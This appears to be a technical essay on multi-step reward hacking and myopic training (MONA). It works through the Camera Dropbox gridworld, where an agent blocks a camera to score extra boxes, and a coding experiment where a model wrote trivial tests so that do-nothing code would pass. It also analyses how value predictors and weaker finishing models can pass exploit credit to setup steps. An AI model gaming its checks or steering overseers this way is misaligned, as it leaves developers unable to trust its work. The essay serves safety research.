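# When the payoff of a reward hack raises the estimated value of the steps that set it up

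## Value predictors and exploits that need an earlier step

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and a rule that the designer wrote turns what happens into a number, the reward. Training makes behaviour that earned a lot of reward more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a survey of the field, divides the process into steps. At each step, the agent receives the current state of the environment and chooses an action, then the environment moves to a new state and the agent gets a reward. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a mapping from states to actions. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end state, after which the environment resets. For example, an episode could be a game of chess, or one attempt by a language model to fix a bug, with each command the model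 issues as a step.

An episode's return is the sum of its rewards. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but a factor of 1 leaves a plain sum. The realized return is the total an episode actually earned under the reward rule used in training, whether or not that rule captured what the designer wanted.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from the value of a state, which is the reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. A chess player who gives up a rook to force checkmate four moves later makes a move with a poor immediate result but a very high value. Value therefore depends on who is playing, because different players would follow the same position with different moves.

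A value predictor is a model that learns to estimate value from past episodes. The simplest kind is a table. A lecture from McGill University (2026) describes building one by running the policy many times, recording the return that followed the first appearance of each state in each run, and averaging the returns for each state. Real problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network replaces it. Each of the network's training examples pairs the steps taken so far in an episode with the return that followed.

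Flaws in a reward rule allow exploits, or reward hacks, which are behaviours that earn high training reward in a way the designer did not intend. Some exploits take a single step, as when a chatbot flatters a user and gets a good rating. Others need preparation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps were jointly necessary for the high return but individually insufficient. The setup step is the early action that earns little by itself but makes the exploit possible, and the payoff step is the later action that collects the reward.

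### Camera Dropbox

The clearest example is a game that Farquhar and colleagues call Camera Dropbox. It is a gridworld, here a four-by-four board on which the agent moves from cell to cell and pushes boxes. There are two boxes on the board, and the bottom left corner has a hole. A camera just outside the right-hand end of the bottom row points left along that row towards the hole. The agent earns +1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps and ends at once if a box goes into the hole in view of the camera.

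The designer wants only one box in the hole, but the agent is rewarded for every box, so only the camera stops it after the first. If the agent pushes a box into the hole in view of the camera after eight steps, the episode ends with a return of 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. To collect a second reward, it has to keep the episode running after the first box goes in. It can do that by pushing one box into the bottom row, between the camera and the hole, to block the view. It can then push the other box down the left-hand column and into the hole unseen, walk back, and push the blocking box in as well. If all this takes 20 steps, the return is 2 − 0.20 = 1.80.

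The step penalty does not discourage this. Fifty steps subtract 0.50 from the reward, so even the slowest two-box episode scores 1.50, while every one-box episode scores less than 1.

The setup step is the push that blocks the camera. Its reward is −0.01, the same as for any idle move, so its value comes entirely from the later reward it makes possible. The second box brings that reward, which the camera was there to prevent.

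The blocking push does not look suspicious either. Both boxes start in the four central cells because the rules keep them off the edges, so a box has to move both down and left to reach the hole. One honest route pushes it down to the bottom row and then left, which also puts a box between the camera and the hole along the way. The honest and exploiting agents differ in the completion, meaning the rest of the episode after a given step. The honest agent pushes the same box into the hole, while the exploiting agent leaves it in place and fetches the other one. A judge who saw only the board after the push could not tell which completion would follow.

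The game comes from a thought experiment in Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015). That version has six blocks, and a simple controller switches the robot off as soon as its camera shows a block in the hole. The robot uses one block to cover the camera's view, pushes the other five into the hole, and then pushes in the first block. Armstrong pointed out that the robot can learn this by trial and error, without understanding the camera or the controller, provided the later rewards somehow reinforce the earlier push that covered the camera's view.

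Language models can learn the same kind of two-part exploit. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The test-writing step earned reward for correct and valid tests, with no credit for covering the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL had begun to write trivial tests. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The weak tests set up the payoff by letting this code pass. The reward for the test-writing step did not catch the problem because every test was correct.

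### Taking the later rewards away

Ordinary RL finds these strategies because it reinforces each action according to all the rewards that follow. It looks for the action a in state s that maximizes r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E[V(s′)] is the expected sum of all later rewards. For the blocking push, the immediate reward is −0.01, and the later rewards include those for two boxes.

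Farquhar and colleagues propose deleting the second term. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), reinforces an action only by what it earns at that step, so an agent gains nothing from preparing a later reward. Without a replacement for that term, the agent would also be close to useless, because every available move on most Camera Dropbox boards earns −0.01 and the immediate reward gives no reason to prefer one to another. When they ran the game without a replacement, the agent needed a longer optimization horizon (more future steps counted in its objective) to learn the task at all.

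The replacement is approval, a reward given to a single step for how useful it is expected to be later. The agent now maximizes r(s, a) + approval(s, a). Usually an overseer, human or machine, judges the step's prospects without waiting to see what happens. In *MONA*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-reward", as opposed to the "foresight-via-optimization" of ordinary RL. Both produce agents that act with the future in mind, but the information about the future comes from different sources.

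The paper also includes a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could do better on its objective by controlling that quantity directly. Under ordinary RL, an agent choosing an action has control incentives over all the states and rewards that follow. Under MONA, it has a control incentive over the approval for the current step but none over later states or rewards. The method is therefore only as safe as the approval, because any foresight the agent acquires in training, good or bad, has to come from that approval.

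With the best possible approval, the results are about as clean as experiments get. Farquhar and colleagues trained neural-network policies on Camera Dropbox with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, ten times with ordinary RL and ten times with MONA. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, extracted the final rates from the data they released:

| Training method | Exploits | Intended behaviour | Fails the task |
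|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Myopic training with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These figures come from the original runs, so they confirm what those runs found but are not a second experiment. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. This makes it unlikely that the myopic agents avoided the exploit only because they had never found it.

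To build the "ideal" approval in that table, Farquhar and colleagues wrote a second reward rule that the agent never received, with +1 for the first box and −1 for each one after it. They computed the best policy under this corrected rule and used that policy's value function as the approval, so each step was scored by how useful it would be to an agent that went on to behave exactly as intended. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of myopic training, but a developer can't do it in practice, since anyone able to write down the corrected rule could train on it directly.

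### A cheap source of foresight

In a realistic system, the obvious source of approval is people, but their labels are expensive. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that PRM800K, the most widely used collection of human judgments on individual reasoning steps, has 800,000 step labels for 12,000 problems, or about 67 per problem. Long tasks make the problem worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work over many steps, reports that a single reward at the end of an episode becomes sparser and noisier per step as episodes lengthen, which has made supervising individual steps a central technical problem.

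Outcome labels, by contrast, take almost no extra work to collect, because any developer who runs RL already has a record of which steps each episode contained and how much reward it earned. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes various methods that turn these labels into scores for steps, to avoid the laborious work of labelling steps by hand. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to judge individual reasoning steps from just 3,200 solutions, each labelled only for its final outcome. It beat every other trained step-judging model in the comparison.

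Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, trained a value predictor for language agents. At each point in an episode, the network estimates the return still to come and the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task. Both estimates are trained on how episodes turned out, without anyone labelling individual steps. An action gets credit when the estimated probability of success rises after it and loses credit when the probability falls. Liu and colleagues use these estimates in ordinary RL to help distinguish useful actions from useless ones, and report gains in success rate of up to 4.1 percentage points.

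A developer can easily use such a predictor in myopic training by fitting it to past returns, applying it to each new step, and giving the agent its estimate as approval. No overseer has to read anything. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the true value of each step under the best possible policy, myopic training recovers that policy. An accurate predictor of the best policy's returns would therefore restore all the performance the agent lost when the developer removed later rewards.

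But "best" in that theorem means best according to the reward in use, and in Camera Dropbox the best policy by that measure blocks the camera. Approval that perfectly predicted the highest obtainable return would teach the myopic agent the exploit that myopic training was supposed to prevent, while approval computed from the corrected reward gives 0%. A predictor fitted to the returns of past episodes falls between those two. If the agent blocked the camera and then scored twice in some of those episodes, the predictor will have learned that positions with a blocked camera come before unusually high returns, and the blocking push will earn approval.

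Heath ran the experiment closest to a direct test, using approval from a learned model in the same game. The best run produced no exploits, but it produced intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes. This is limited evidence, because training lasted 1,536 steps, against roughly a million in the original work, and an agent that fails this often has few chances to exploit anything. The approval score was also calculated by subtracting the score of a hacking classifier from that of an intended-behaviour classifier. A predictor fitted to returns has no such labels, so it would assign a higher value to two boxes in the hole than to one.

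Myopic training stops the reward for the second box from directly reinforcing the push that blocks the camera, but it is an open question how much of that reward still reinforces the push through the value predictor. Farquhar and colleagues would avoid this risk altogether by keeping approval independent of outcomes, which means giving up the predictor as an easy source of approval. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much extra approval the predictor gives to blocking the camera. A small amount might never outweigh the approval for the honest alternative, but a large amount would bring the exploit back in full.

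## How an exploit's payoff enters the estimate for a setup step

An exploit's payoff affects the estimated value of a setup step through an average. A value predictor is trained on many episodes that begin with the same steps and end differently, and it has to give one estimate for all of them. That estimate depends on the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training is designed to minimize.

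The usual loss is squared error, which *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes for the value network in PPO. Training minimizes the average of (v − G)², where v is the prediction and G is the return that followed. Suppose the agent blocked the camera in the same way in ten episodes, then earned 1.80 in three of them and 0.50 in the other seven. Predicting 0.50, the most common return, gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 1.30² = 0.51, and predicting 1.80 gives 1.18. Predicting 0.89, the mean of the ten returns, gives the lowest possible error, 0.35.

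For any set of returns G, the average of (v − G)² equals the variance of the returns plus (v − mean)². The prediction v doesn't affect the variance, so the total is smallest when v equals the mean. Here, that is the mean return among episodes that contained these particular steps, which statisticians call a conditional mean.

Many tasks are scored only as pass or fail, and a predictor for them outputs a probability of success, v. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that developers train such models with either squared error or cross-entropy. The cross-entropy loss is −log v when the episode succeeds and −log(1 − v) when it fails. If a share p of the episodes succeed, the average loss is −p log v − (1 − p) log(1 − v). Its slope is −p/v + (1 − p)/(1 − v), which is zero only at v = p. If success counts as 1 and failure as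 0, p is also the mean outcome, so minimizing cross-entropy leads to the conditional mean, as minimizing squared error does.

In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) prove the squared-error version of this result for a common way of labelling maths solutions, in which every step is labelled right or wrong according to the final answer. The predictor that minimises squared error then gives each partial solution a value equal to the share of its sampled completions that reached the right answer.

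Switching to a similar loss would not keep the exploit's payoff out of the estimate. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (2024) classes squared error and cross-entropy as Bregman divergences, a family of losses for which the conditional mean is the unique best prediction. According to *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026), under mild conditions these are the only losses that lead to the mean. Absolute error leads to the median, which is 0.50 in the ten-episode example, and the three exploits do not affect it. But the median would jump to 1.80 once more than half the episodes contained exploits. It would also be a poor guide on hard problems, because every step that leaves the chance of success below one half would score 0.

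A real network may not reach the conditional mean. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's value networks barely beat random guessing at ranking alternative steps in maths problems. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) reports that copied outcome labels use data efficiently but give less accurate estimates than sampling several completions from each step and averaging the results. Such errors can raise or lower the credit for a setup step. The mean is still the training target, so a more accurate predictor will come closer to it.

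### The credit formula and the break-even rate

The completions that follow a setup step either carry out the exploit or don't. Let q be the share that do, which is the conditional exploit rate. Let X be the mean return after the setup when the exploit follows, and N the mean return when it does not. The estimated value of the setup step is then

V(setup) = qX + (1 − q)N = N + q(X − N)

The estimated value of a setup step is exactly N + q(X − N), because the mean of a group is the weighted mean of its parts. Here q is the fraction of completions that exploit the setup, X is the average reward of those completions, and N is what the setup would be worth if no completion exploited it. The term q(X − N) is the hacking credit. It is proportional to q, so even a rare exploit counts. If one completion in twenty exploits the setup, the step gets a twentieth of the difference between X and N. The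 formula assumes that later rewards are not discounted and that the labels average over completions instead of taking the best of several.

Whether the credit changes the agent's behaviour depends on what else the agent could do. Let A be the mean return of the honest alternative. The two options have equal value when qX + (1 − q)N = A, which gives the break-even rate:

q* = (A − N) / (X − N)

Above q*, an agent that follows the predictor's approval prefers the setup step. Below q*, it prefers the honest alternative, even though the setup step still gets some hacking credit.

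An exploit rate below break-even favours the honest alternative only if the setup is the worse choice when no exploit follows, meaning N is less than A. Some setups don't meet this condition. In the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, weak tests are easier to pass for correct and incorrect programs alike, so N is probably at least as high as A. A predictor fitted to those returns would then favour weak tests even if q were zero.

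### Camera Dropbox in numbers

Farquhar and colleagues start each Camera Dropbox episode from a random position, so the number of steps varies. For a worked example, assume the following:

- The honest route takes 10 steps, so A = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.
- The exploit takes 20 steps, as in the earlier example, so X = 1.80.
- Without the exploit, an agent that has blocked the camera gets one box into the hole unseen and never manages the second, so the episode runs to the 50-step limit and N = 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

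These returns cover whole episodes. The steps before the agent chooses a route reduce the return by the same amount in all three cases, so leaving them out would not change the break-even rate, which is 0.40 / 1.30, or about 0.31.

| Conditional exploit rate (q) | Hacking credit | Value of blocking the camera | Compared with the honest route (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.27 lower |
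| 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.90 | equal |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.25 higher |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.54 | 0.64 higher |

The break-even rate of 0.31 depends heavily on the assumptions, especially the one about N, so it should not be taken as a general safety margin. An honest agent may block the camera only in passing and still finish in 10 steps. If half of the non-exploiting completions do this, N rises to 0.70 and the break-even rate falls to 0.18. If all of them do, N equals A and the break-even rate is zero, so a single exploit in the data puts the blocking push ahead.

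A larger payoff also lowers the break-even rate. Farquhar and colleagues built a version of the game with four boxes. If an agent could get all four into the hole in 40 steps, X would be 3.60 and the break-even rate 0.13. Inefficient honest play lowers the rate too. If the honest route took 40 steps instead of 10, A would be 0.60 and the break-even rate in the two-box game would be 0.08. A predictor trained on a weak agent's episodes may therefore favour the setup at exploit rates that would be harmless with a stronger agent.

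### Why a rare exploit can earn nearly full credit

A developer watching for reward hacking will probably track the overall exploit rate, which is the share of all training episodes that contain the exploit. The formula uses the conditional rate, which can be much higher.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 episodes contain the exploit and 1.25% contain the setup step. The camera is then blocked in 125 episodes, and 100 of those go on to score twice. The conditional exploit rate is 100/125 = 0.8, and the mean return of the 125 episodes is (100 × 1.80 + 25 × 0.50) / 125 = 1.54. The other 9,875 episodes don't affect this average because the camera was never blocked in them. A developer who read 100 random episodes would have a 37% chance of finding no exploit, even though the blocking push was getting 80% of the credit it would get if all 125 episodes scored twice.

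The setup step can also be much more common than the exploit. If 1% of episodes exploit but half of all episodes block the camera, perhaps because the honest route often passes in front of it, then q is only 0.02 and the push is worth 0.53. With exploits at 1%, the setup step has to appear in at least 3.25% of episodes to keep q at or below the break-even rate of 0.31. To check this, the developer has to know which step is the setup, and they can't tell from an exploit that nobody has noticed. The returns alone are enough to raise the predictor's estimate, even if nobody has identified the setup step.

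These figures also assume that the predictor can distinguish a blocking push from similar-looking steps. If it can't, the estimate depends on the combined rate for the blocking push and those steps.

Every episode with the exploit also contains the setup, so q is at least the exploit rate across all episodes. In the data Heath extracted, agents trained with ordinary RL used the exploit in 91.5% of episodes, so q for their blocking pushes was at least 0.915. With the step counts assumed above, a predictor fitted to their episodes would estimate the push's value at 1.69 or more, compared with 0.90 for the honest route.

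### The estimate is a correlation

The conditional mean describes what tended to follow a step in the data, not what the step would cause if a different agent took it.

Suppose the data come from several versions of an agent. Of the 125 episodes with a blocked camera, 100 come from a version that always goes on to exploit, and 25 from versions that never do. The predictor's only input is the board, so it gives the push a value of 1.54 regardless of which version makes it. For an agent that never exploits, the push is worth 0.50, which is 0.40 less than the honest route. Approval from this predictor would still teach that agent to block the camera, because the estimate reflects how often the agents in the data went on to exploit after the push.

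If only exploiting agents reached the positions between the push and the second box, the predictor will rate those positions highly as well. An agent with no tendency to exploit could then learn the whole exploit one approved step at a time. This is a deduction from the formula, and it doesn't require the approval to be badly designed.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example of an accurate prediction that would make bad advice. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast, which also raises glucose. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrates are less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast explains the reading. The best predictor therefore gives a lower estimate of diabetes after a large breakfast, even though eating one does not prevent the disease.

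*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for deciding which steps deserve credit, gives the conditions for learning a step's effect from recorded episodes. The two actions being compared must start from the same state, and each must have some chance of occurring there. The choice between them must also be unrelated to how the episode would have gone under either one. Camera Dropbox data from a mix of agents break this last condition, because the agents that block the camera are the ones able to benefit from doing so.

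Zhang also shows how misleading records can be when they omit something important. If a hidden coin decides whether an agent acts, and every recorded episode earns a reward of 1, the action could be helpful because the agents that acted would otherwise have failed, or harmful because the agents that held back would have failed if they had acted. Both cases produce the same records, so no amount of this kind of data could settle whether the action deserves positive or negative credit.

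Sampling fresh completions from the current model removes the mixture of agents from the estimate. During training, Kazemnejad and colleagues feed a partial solution back to the model, sample several completions and average their returns, so the average reflects how often the current model exploits. Setup steps get no hacking credit if the model never exploits, but they get the full amount the formula gives if it often does.

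### Approval as value or as change in value

A developer can turn the predictor's estimates into approval by giving the agent either the value after each step or the change in value that the step produced. Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as an estimate of the improvement in future prospects, which suggests the change in value, but they use the value itself in their proofs and in Camera Dropbox.

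Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* for scoring a step by how much it changes the chance of success, because value mixes the quality of the step with the promise of the position it started from. In their example, a search that ranks steps by value keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position and drops one that raises it by 0.20 from a weaker position.

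This matters when a search compares steps from different positions, but an agent choosing its next move compares steps from the same position. In the example with 125 blocked cameras, suppose all the other episodes take the honest route. The value before the choice is then 0.0125 × 1.54 + 0.9875 × 0.90, or about 0.91. The change in value is +0.63 for blocking the camera and −0.01 for the honest move. The gap is still 0.64 because the same number was subtracted from both values, and the break-even rate is also unchanged.

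The choice matters more when training adds up the scores of many steps. Gao and colleagues used a model's step scores as extra rewards in ordinary RL, and the language model learned to pad its solutions with useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One padded solution received a total reward of 146.42. Rewarding the difference between neighbouring scores limits the total, because the intermediate scores cancel. *Stop Summation* (2025) also found that adding up step scores led to reward hacking, in which the model produced thinking steps instead of steps that solved the problem.

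Myopic training mostly avoids this, since no step gets credit for the scores of later ones. But one proposed remedy would increase the credit that setup steps get for a hack. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that rewards from ordinary step scores rose quickly while accuracy fell, and that tying step rewards closely to the final outcome avoided the problem. That works for maths, where the outcome is a correct answer. In Camera Dropbox, the outcome reward is itself the flaw, so tying approval more closely to it adds more of the exploit's payoff to the setup steps' rewards.

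Both forms of approval include the payoff if the predictor accurately tracks the agent's current behaviour. Ordinary policy-gradient RL, the family of methods that includes PPO, adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, r + V(s′) − V(s), where r is the immediate reward and V(s) and V(s′) are the values before and after the step. A myopic agent that receives r plus the change in value as approval learns from the same quantity. Leaving out V(s) makes the updates noisier but does not change their average, because V(s) is the same for every action in that state. Myopic training with such a predictor therefore makes the same average update as ordinary RL, and reinforces the push that blocks the camera just as strongly.

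## Three views of how much hacking credit gets through

An accurate value predictor for an agent that exploits reward hacks passes on all the hacking credit the formula allows. Other kinds of approval may pass on less. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly state the first view, that developers should keep outcomes out of approval altogether. A second view, mostly from the same paper, is that the amount of credit passed on depends on who finishes the episode after the step in question. Applying this view to value predictors is an inference. A third possibility is that learned predictors are too inaccurate to carry much credit back to an early step. None of the researchers discussed here argues for this view, which is inferred from how poorly such predictors have performed.

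### Keeping outcomes out of approval

Farquhar and colleagues require that approval not depend on observing the outcome of the agent's action. In their blog post, they exclude "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes", and a value predictor fitted to returns is a clear case. The overseer can still read the agent's explanation of its step, ask a language model for an opinion, or spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences. In the comments, Shah would even let the overseer see an action's immediate result, such as the page that opens after a click, to avoid silly mistakes.

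The argument for the rule starts from the theorem on control incentives, which Farquhar and colleagues prove with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something its training maximizes. In ordinary RL, a chain leads from the push that blocks the camera, through every later board, to the reward for the second box. Myopic training leaves the arrows in place but removes the second box's reward from the objective for the push, so the chain no longer reaches anything in that objective.

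If the overseer watches the whole episode before scoring the push, a new arrow runs from the later reward to the approval, and the chain is complete again. If the approval instead comes from a predictor fitted to earlier episodes and then frozen, it depends only on the current board and move, so nothing later in the episode can change it. The theorem still holds, and the agent has no incentive to control later rewards. But it will still block the camera if the predictor rates a blocked camera highly enough.

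Their theorem about ideal approval shows how high that rating can go. Let the approval for action a in state s be the expected value of the next state s′ under the best possible policy. The myopic agent then maximizes

r(s, a) + E[V\*(s′)] = Q\*(s, a)

The optimal Q-function, Q\*(s, a), is the highest expected return obtainable after taking action a in state s. Picking the action with the highest Q\* in every state is an optimal policy for the reward in use. In Camera Dropbox, this policy exploits every blocked camera, so q = 1 in the credit formula. With the step counts assumed earlier, the blocking push then gets the maximum hacking credit, 1.30.

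Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained under their rule, which keeps outcomes out of the credit for earlier steps, would miss brilliant strategies that nobody could foresee, as well as harmful ones. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025 they judged that this loss outweighed the benefit for the systems of the day, and they proposed the method for much more capable ones.

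### Ngo and Shah on approval and reward

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training has no clear safety benefit. If one agent is trained by ordinary RL on a reward R, and another is trained myopically with approval equal to the optimal Q-function for R, the same behaviour scores best for both. If the first agent benefits from a long-term plan to reach a highly rewarded state, the second benefits from working out the same plan, because that is how it finds the actions with the highest approval.

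The argument also runs in the other direction. Any approval function M is the optimal Q-function of some reward, namely

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Adding the discounted value of the best next action to this reward gives back M(s, a). A developer who can supply good approval could therefore, at least in principle, convert it into a reward and use ordinary RL.

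Ngo concluded that a supervisor who can train a competitive agent myopically must already be evaluating long-term consequences, and runs the same risk of being misled. In Ngo's example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the book includes propaganda in favour of AI. The supervisor has to predict the rest of the book to judge the first paragraph. A prediction detailed enough to be useful will include the propaganda, which may persuade the supervisor.

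Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, agreed that perfect approval and perfect reward are interchangeable, and that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks only about the short term. But Shah replied that when feedback is imperfect, small errors in reward can make catastrophic behaviour the best strategy, while small errors in approval probably won't. Shah's example was a boat-racing game in which the agent went round in circles, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race, which a person judging each move would not have approved.

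Ngo replied with the example of a berry-collecting agent. If the supervisor approves whatever actions they expect to bring in more berries, the agent learns to acquire power to get berries, as it would under a simple reward. Shah answered that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove. The two eventually traced their disagreement to whether people can approve of an action on any basis other than how good they expect its consequences to be.

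That disagreement doesn't arise for a value predictor, which only estimates consequences as measured by the training reward. It will rate the circling boat highly if circling scores well. Shah's defence therefore applies to human approval but not to a value predictor used in its place, which Ngo's equivalence describes almost exactly.

The exchange also covered a compromise that Shah had suggested and Ngo called semi-myopia, in which the supervisor scores each step after the episode ends. This would help with actions like sending an email, which is hard to judge before the reply arrives. Ngo pointed out that if a series of steps misleads the supervisor into thinking the final state is excellent, every step gets credit, just as in ordinary RL. The MONA paper's rule now forbids this kind of scoring. A value predictor scores steps in much the same way, but uses the average result of past episodes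 instead of the result of the current one.

### Whether a small leak does serious harm

A complete ban on outcomes would be easier to justify if even a little misplaced value did serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a similar-sounding result. It studies reward functions that conflate reward with value by rewarding the agent for reaching states that are useful only as a route to something else. Up to scale and a constant, such a reward equals (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value, so β measures the degree of conflation.

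Their example has three states. The agent spends a long time in a common state, receives a reward of -1 for passing through an intermediate state, then receives a large reward in a goal state and returns to the common state. Suppose the large reward is 20 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A round trip then takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

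If a faulty reward function gives a reward of 1 for being in the intermediate state, a twentieth of the goal's reward, then staying there forever earns 1 per step, while going round earns only 21/102, or 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, has this effect once the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. They cite the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward stood on the top rung of a ladder instead of finishing the level.

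This result doesn't carry over to myopic training. The agent in the example maximizes its long-run average reward, so it benefits from collecting the misplaced credit at every step. A myopic agent doesn't add up credit across steps, so it would behave correctly here even if its approval were the full value function (equivalent to β = 1). With the numbers above, the goal state is worth 1.19 more than the intermediate state, so the agent would move on.

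The value that leaks in this example also comes from a goal the designer wanted, not from a hack. The paper therefore supports the idea that small leaks matter, but only by analogy. It is a reminder that a leak's size is a poor guide to its effect. For a myopic agent, a leak matters if it changes which step gets the higher score. Even a very small leak can do that when the setup, without the exploit, is worth about as much as the honest alternative.

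### Who finishes the episode

Farquhar and colleagues do not treat all use of outcomes as equally dangerous. They list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer decides on approval | Exploits that can still earn approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves steps that would help | Only those that fit the overseer's own plan |
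| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does | Those whose setup looks useful to the overseer |
| Delegates the prediction to a prediction market or a research team | Those the forecasters foresee but don't report as exploits |
| Finishes the episode themselves, in a simulator or for real, and uses the return | Those the overseer might complete without realizing it |
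| Has the agent finish the episode in a simulator | Nearly all those that ordinary RL would reward, except any that depend on something missing from the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the real episode, and repeats ordinary RL's calculation | All those that ordinary RL would reward |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments with language models. In the third method, the overseer never observes an outcome, but the forecasters may be good enough to predict a high reward from an exploit that the overseer would have missed. A sufficiently good forecast can give the setup steps the same credit that an observed outcome would, so keeping outcomes out of the calculation is not always enough to block that credit.

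The fourth method is the most important for value predictors. It bases approval directly on an outcome, but Farquhar and colleagues say it still prevents exploits that the overseer has a negligible chance of completing. The credit formula gives the same result, because q now describes the overseer's behaviour instead of the agent's. If a person who took over after the camera was blocked scored twice in only 1 of 100 attempts, the hacking credit would be 0.013. Under the earlier assumptions, the blocking push would be worth 0.51 and the honest route 0.90.

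The best argument against a complete ban is that outcomes from someone who rarely exploits contain information about which steps work and almost no hacking credit. The agent can also become better than the person who supplies them, which is an advantage over imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval is the value function of an expert's policy, the myopic agent earns at least as much as the expert from every state, because it always picks the action that would give the best return if the expert took over afterwards.

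How unlikely an exploit must be to count as "negligibly likely" depends on the size of its payoff, though. Suppose an exploit let the agent overwrite its own score and earn 1,000. If a person would stumble on it once in 1,000 attempts, that chance would add about 1 to the setup's value, more than the whole honest route is worth.

The exploit rate can also depend on the agent. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent that can influence the overseer has an incentive to start an exploit and steer the overseer into finishing it. This happened when they used a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, to finish a loan-approval task. A rate measured before training may therefore be too low for the setups the agent later learns.

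A value predictor, which isn't in the list, resembles the fourth method if people finished the episodes it learned from and is close to the last two if the agent did. If people finished some and the agent finished others, the exploit rate falls in between, weighted by how often each continued from the setup.

Nobody has yet tested the whole list. Farquhar and colleagues left that to future work, and Heath calls it a conjecture that safety falls steadily along the list. Heath's runs used ideal approval, noisy and deliberately flawed versions of it, and learned classifiers. Heath's proposed next experiments include approval from episodes that the overseer or the agent finishes in simulation.

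### Letting a weaker model finish

People are slow, so a developer might prefer to have a weaker model finish the task. Caleb Biddulph, a co-author of the MONA paper, proposed this kind of setup in *5 ways to improve CoT faithfulness*, a post about keeping a model's written reasoning honest. A strong model writes the next step, a weaker frozen model completes the task from there, and the result becomes the strong model's reward. In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Biddulph wrote that his method ties reward more closely to real outcomes than MONA does, but needs more samples and might let the strong model manipulate the weak one into a multi-step exploit.

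Another commenter thought this risk was serious. The weak model would have to reject bad subgoals very reliably, or the strong model would learn to spend part of its reasoning steering the weak one towards them. Once the strong model worked alone, it could easily follow the same subgoals. In terms of the formula, the strong model would learn to find the setups with the highest q, so the average exploit rate across all setups understates the risk.

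In a related proposal, a weaker, trusted model makes the decisions, and the developer trains the stronger model to offer advice that the weaker one rates highly. One reply pointed out that if the developer also trains the weaker model to succeed at the task, it will learn to accept all the advice and stop constraining the stronger one. Without that training, the weaker model remains a constraint, but it is the only one the developer can deploy as an agent. A finisher that is bad at the honest task also lowers the break-even rate, as inefficient honest play does in Camera Dropbox.

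### Whether inaccurate predictors offer protection

The argument so far assumes a predictor whose estimates are close to the conditional mean. Real predictors may be much less accurate, like the value networks that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested. A network that can't distinguish good steps from bad ones may also fail to learn that a box in the bottom row leads to a second reward a dozen moves later.

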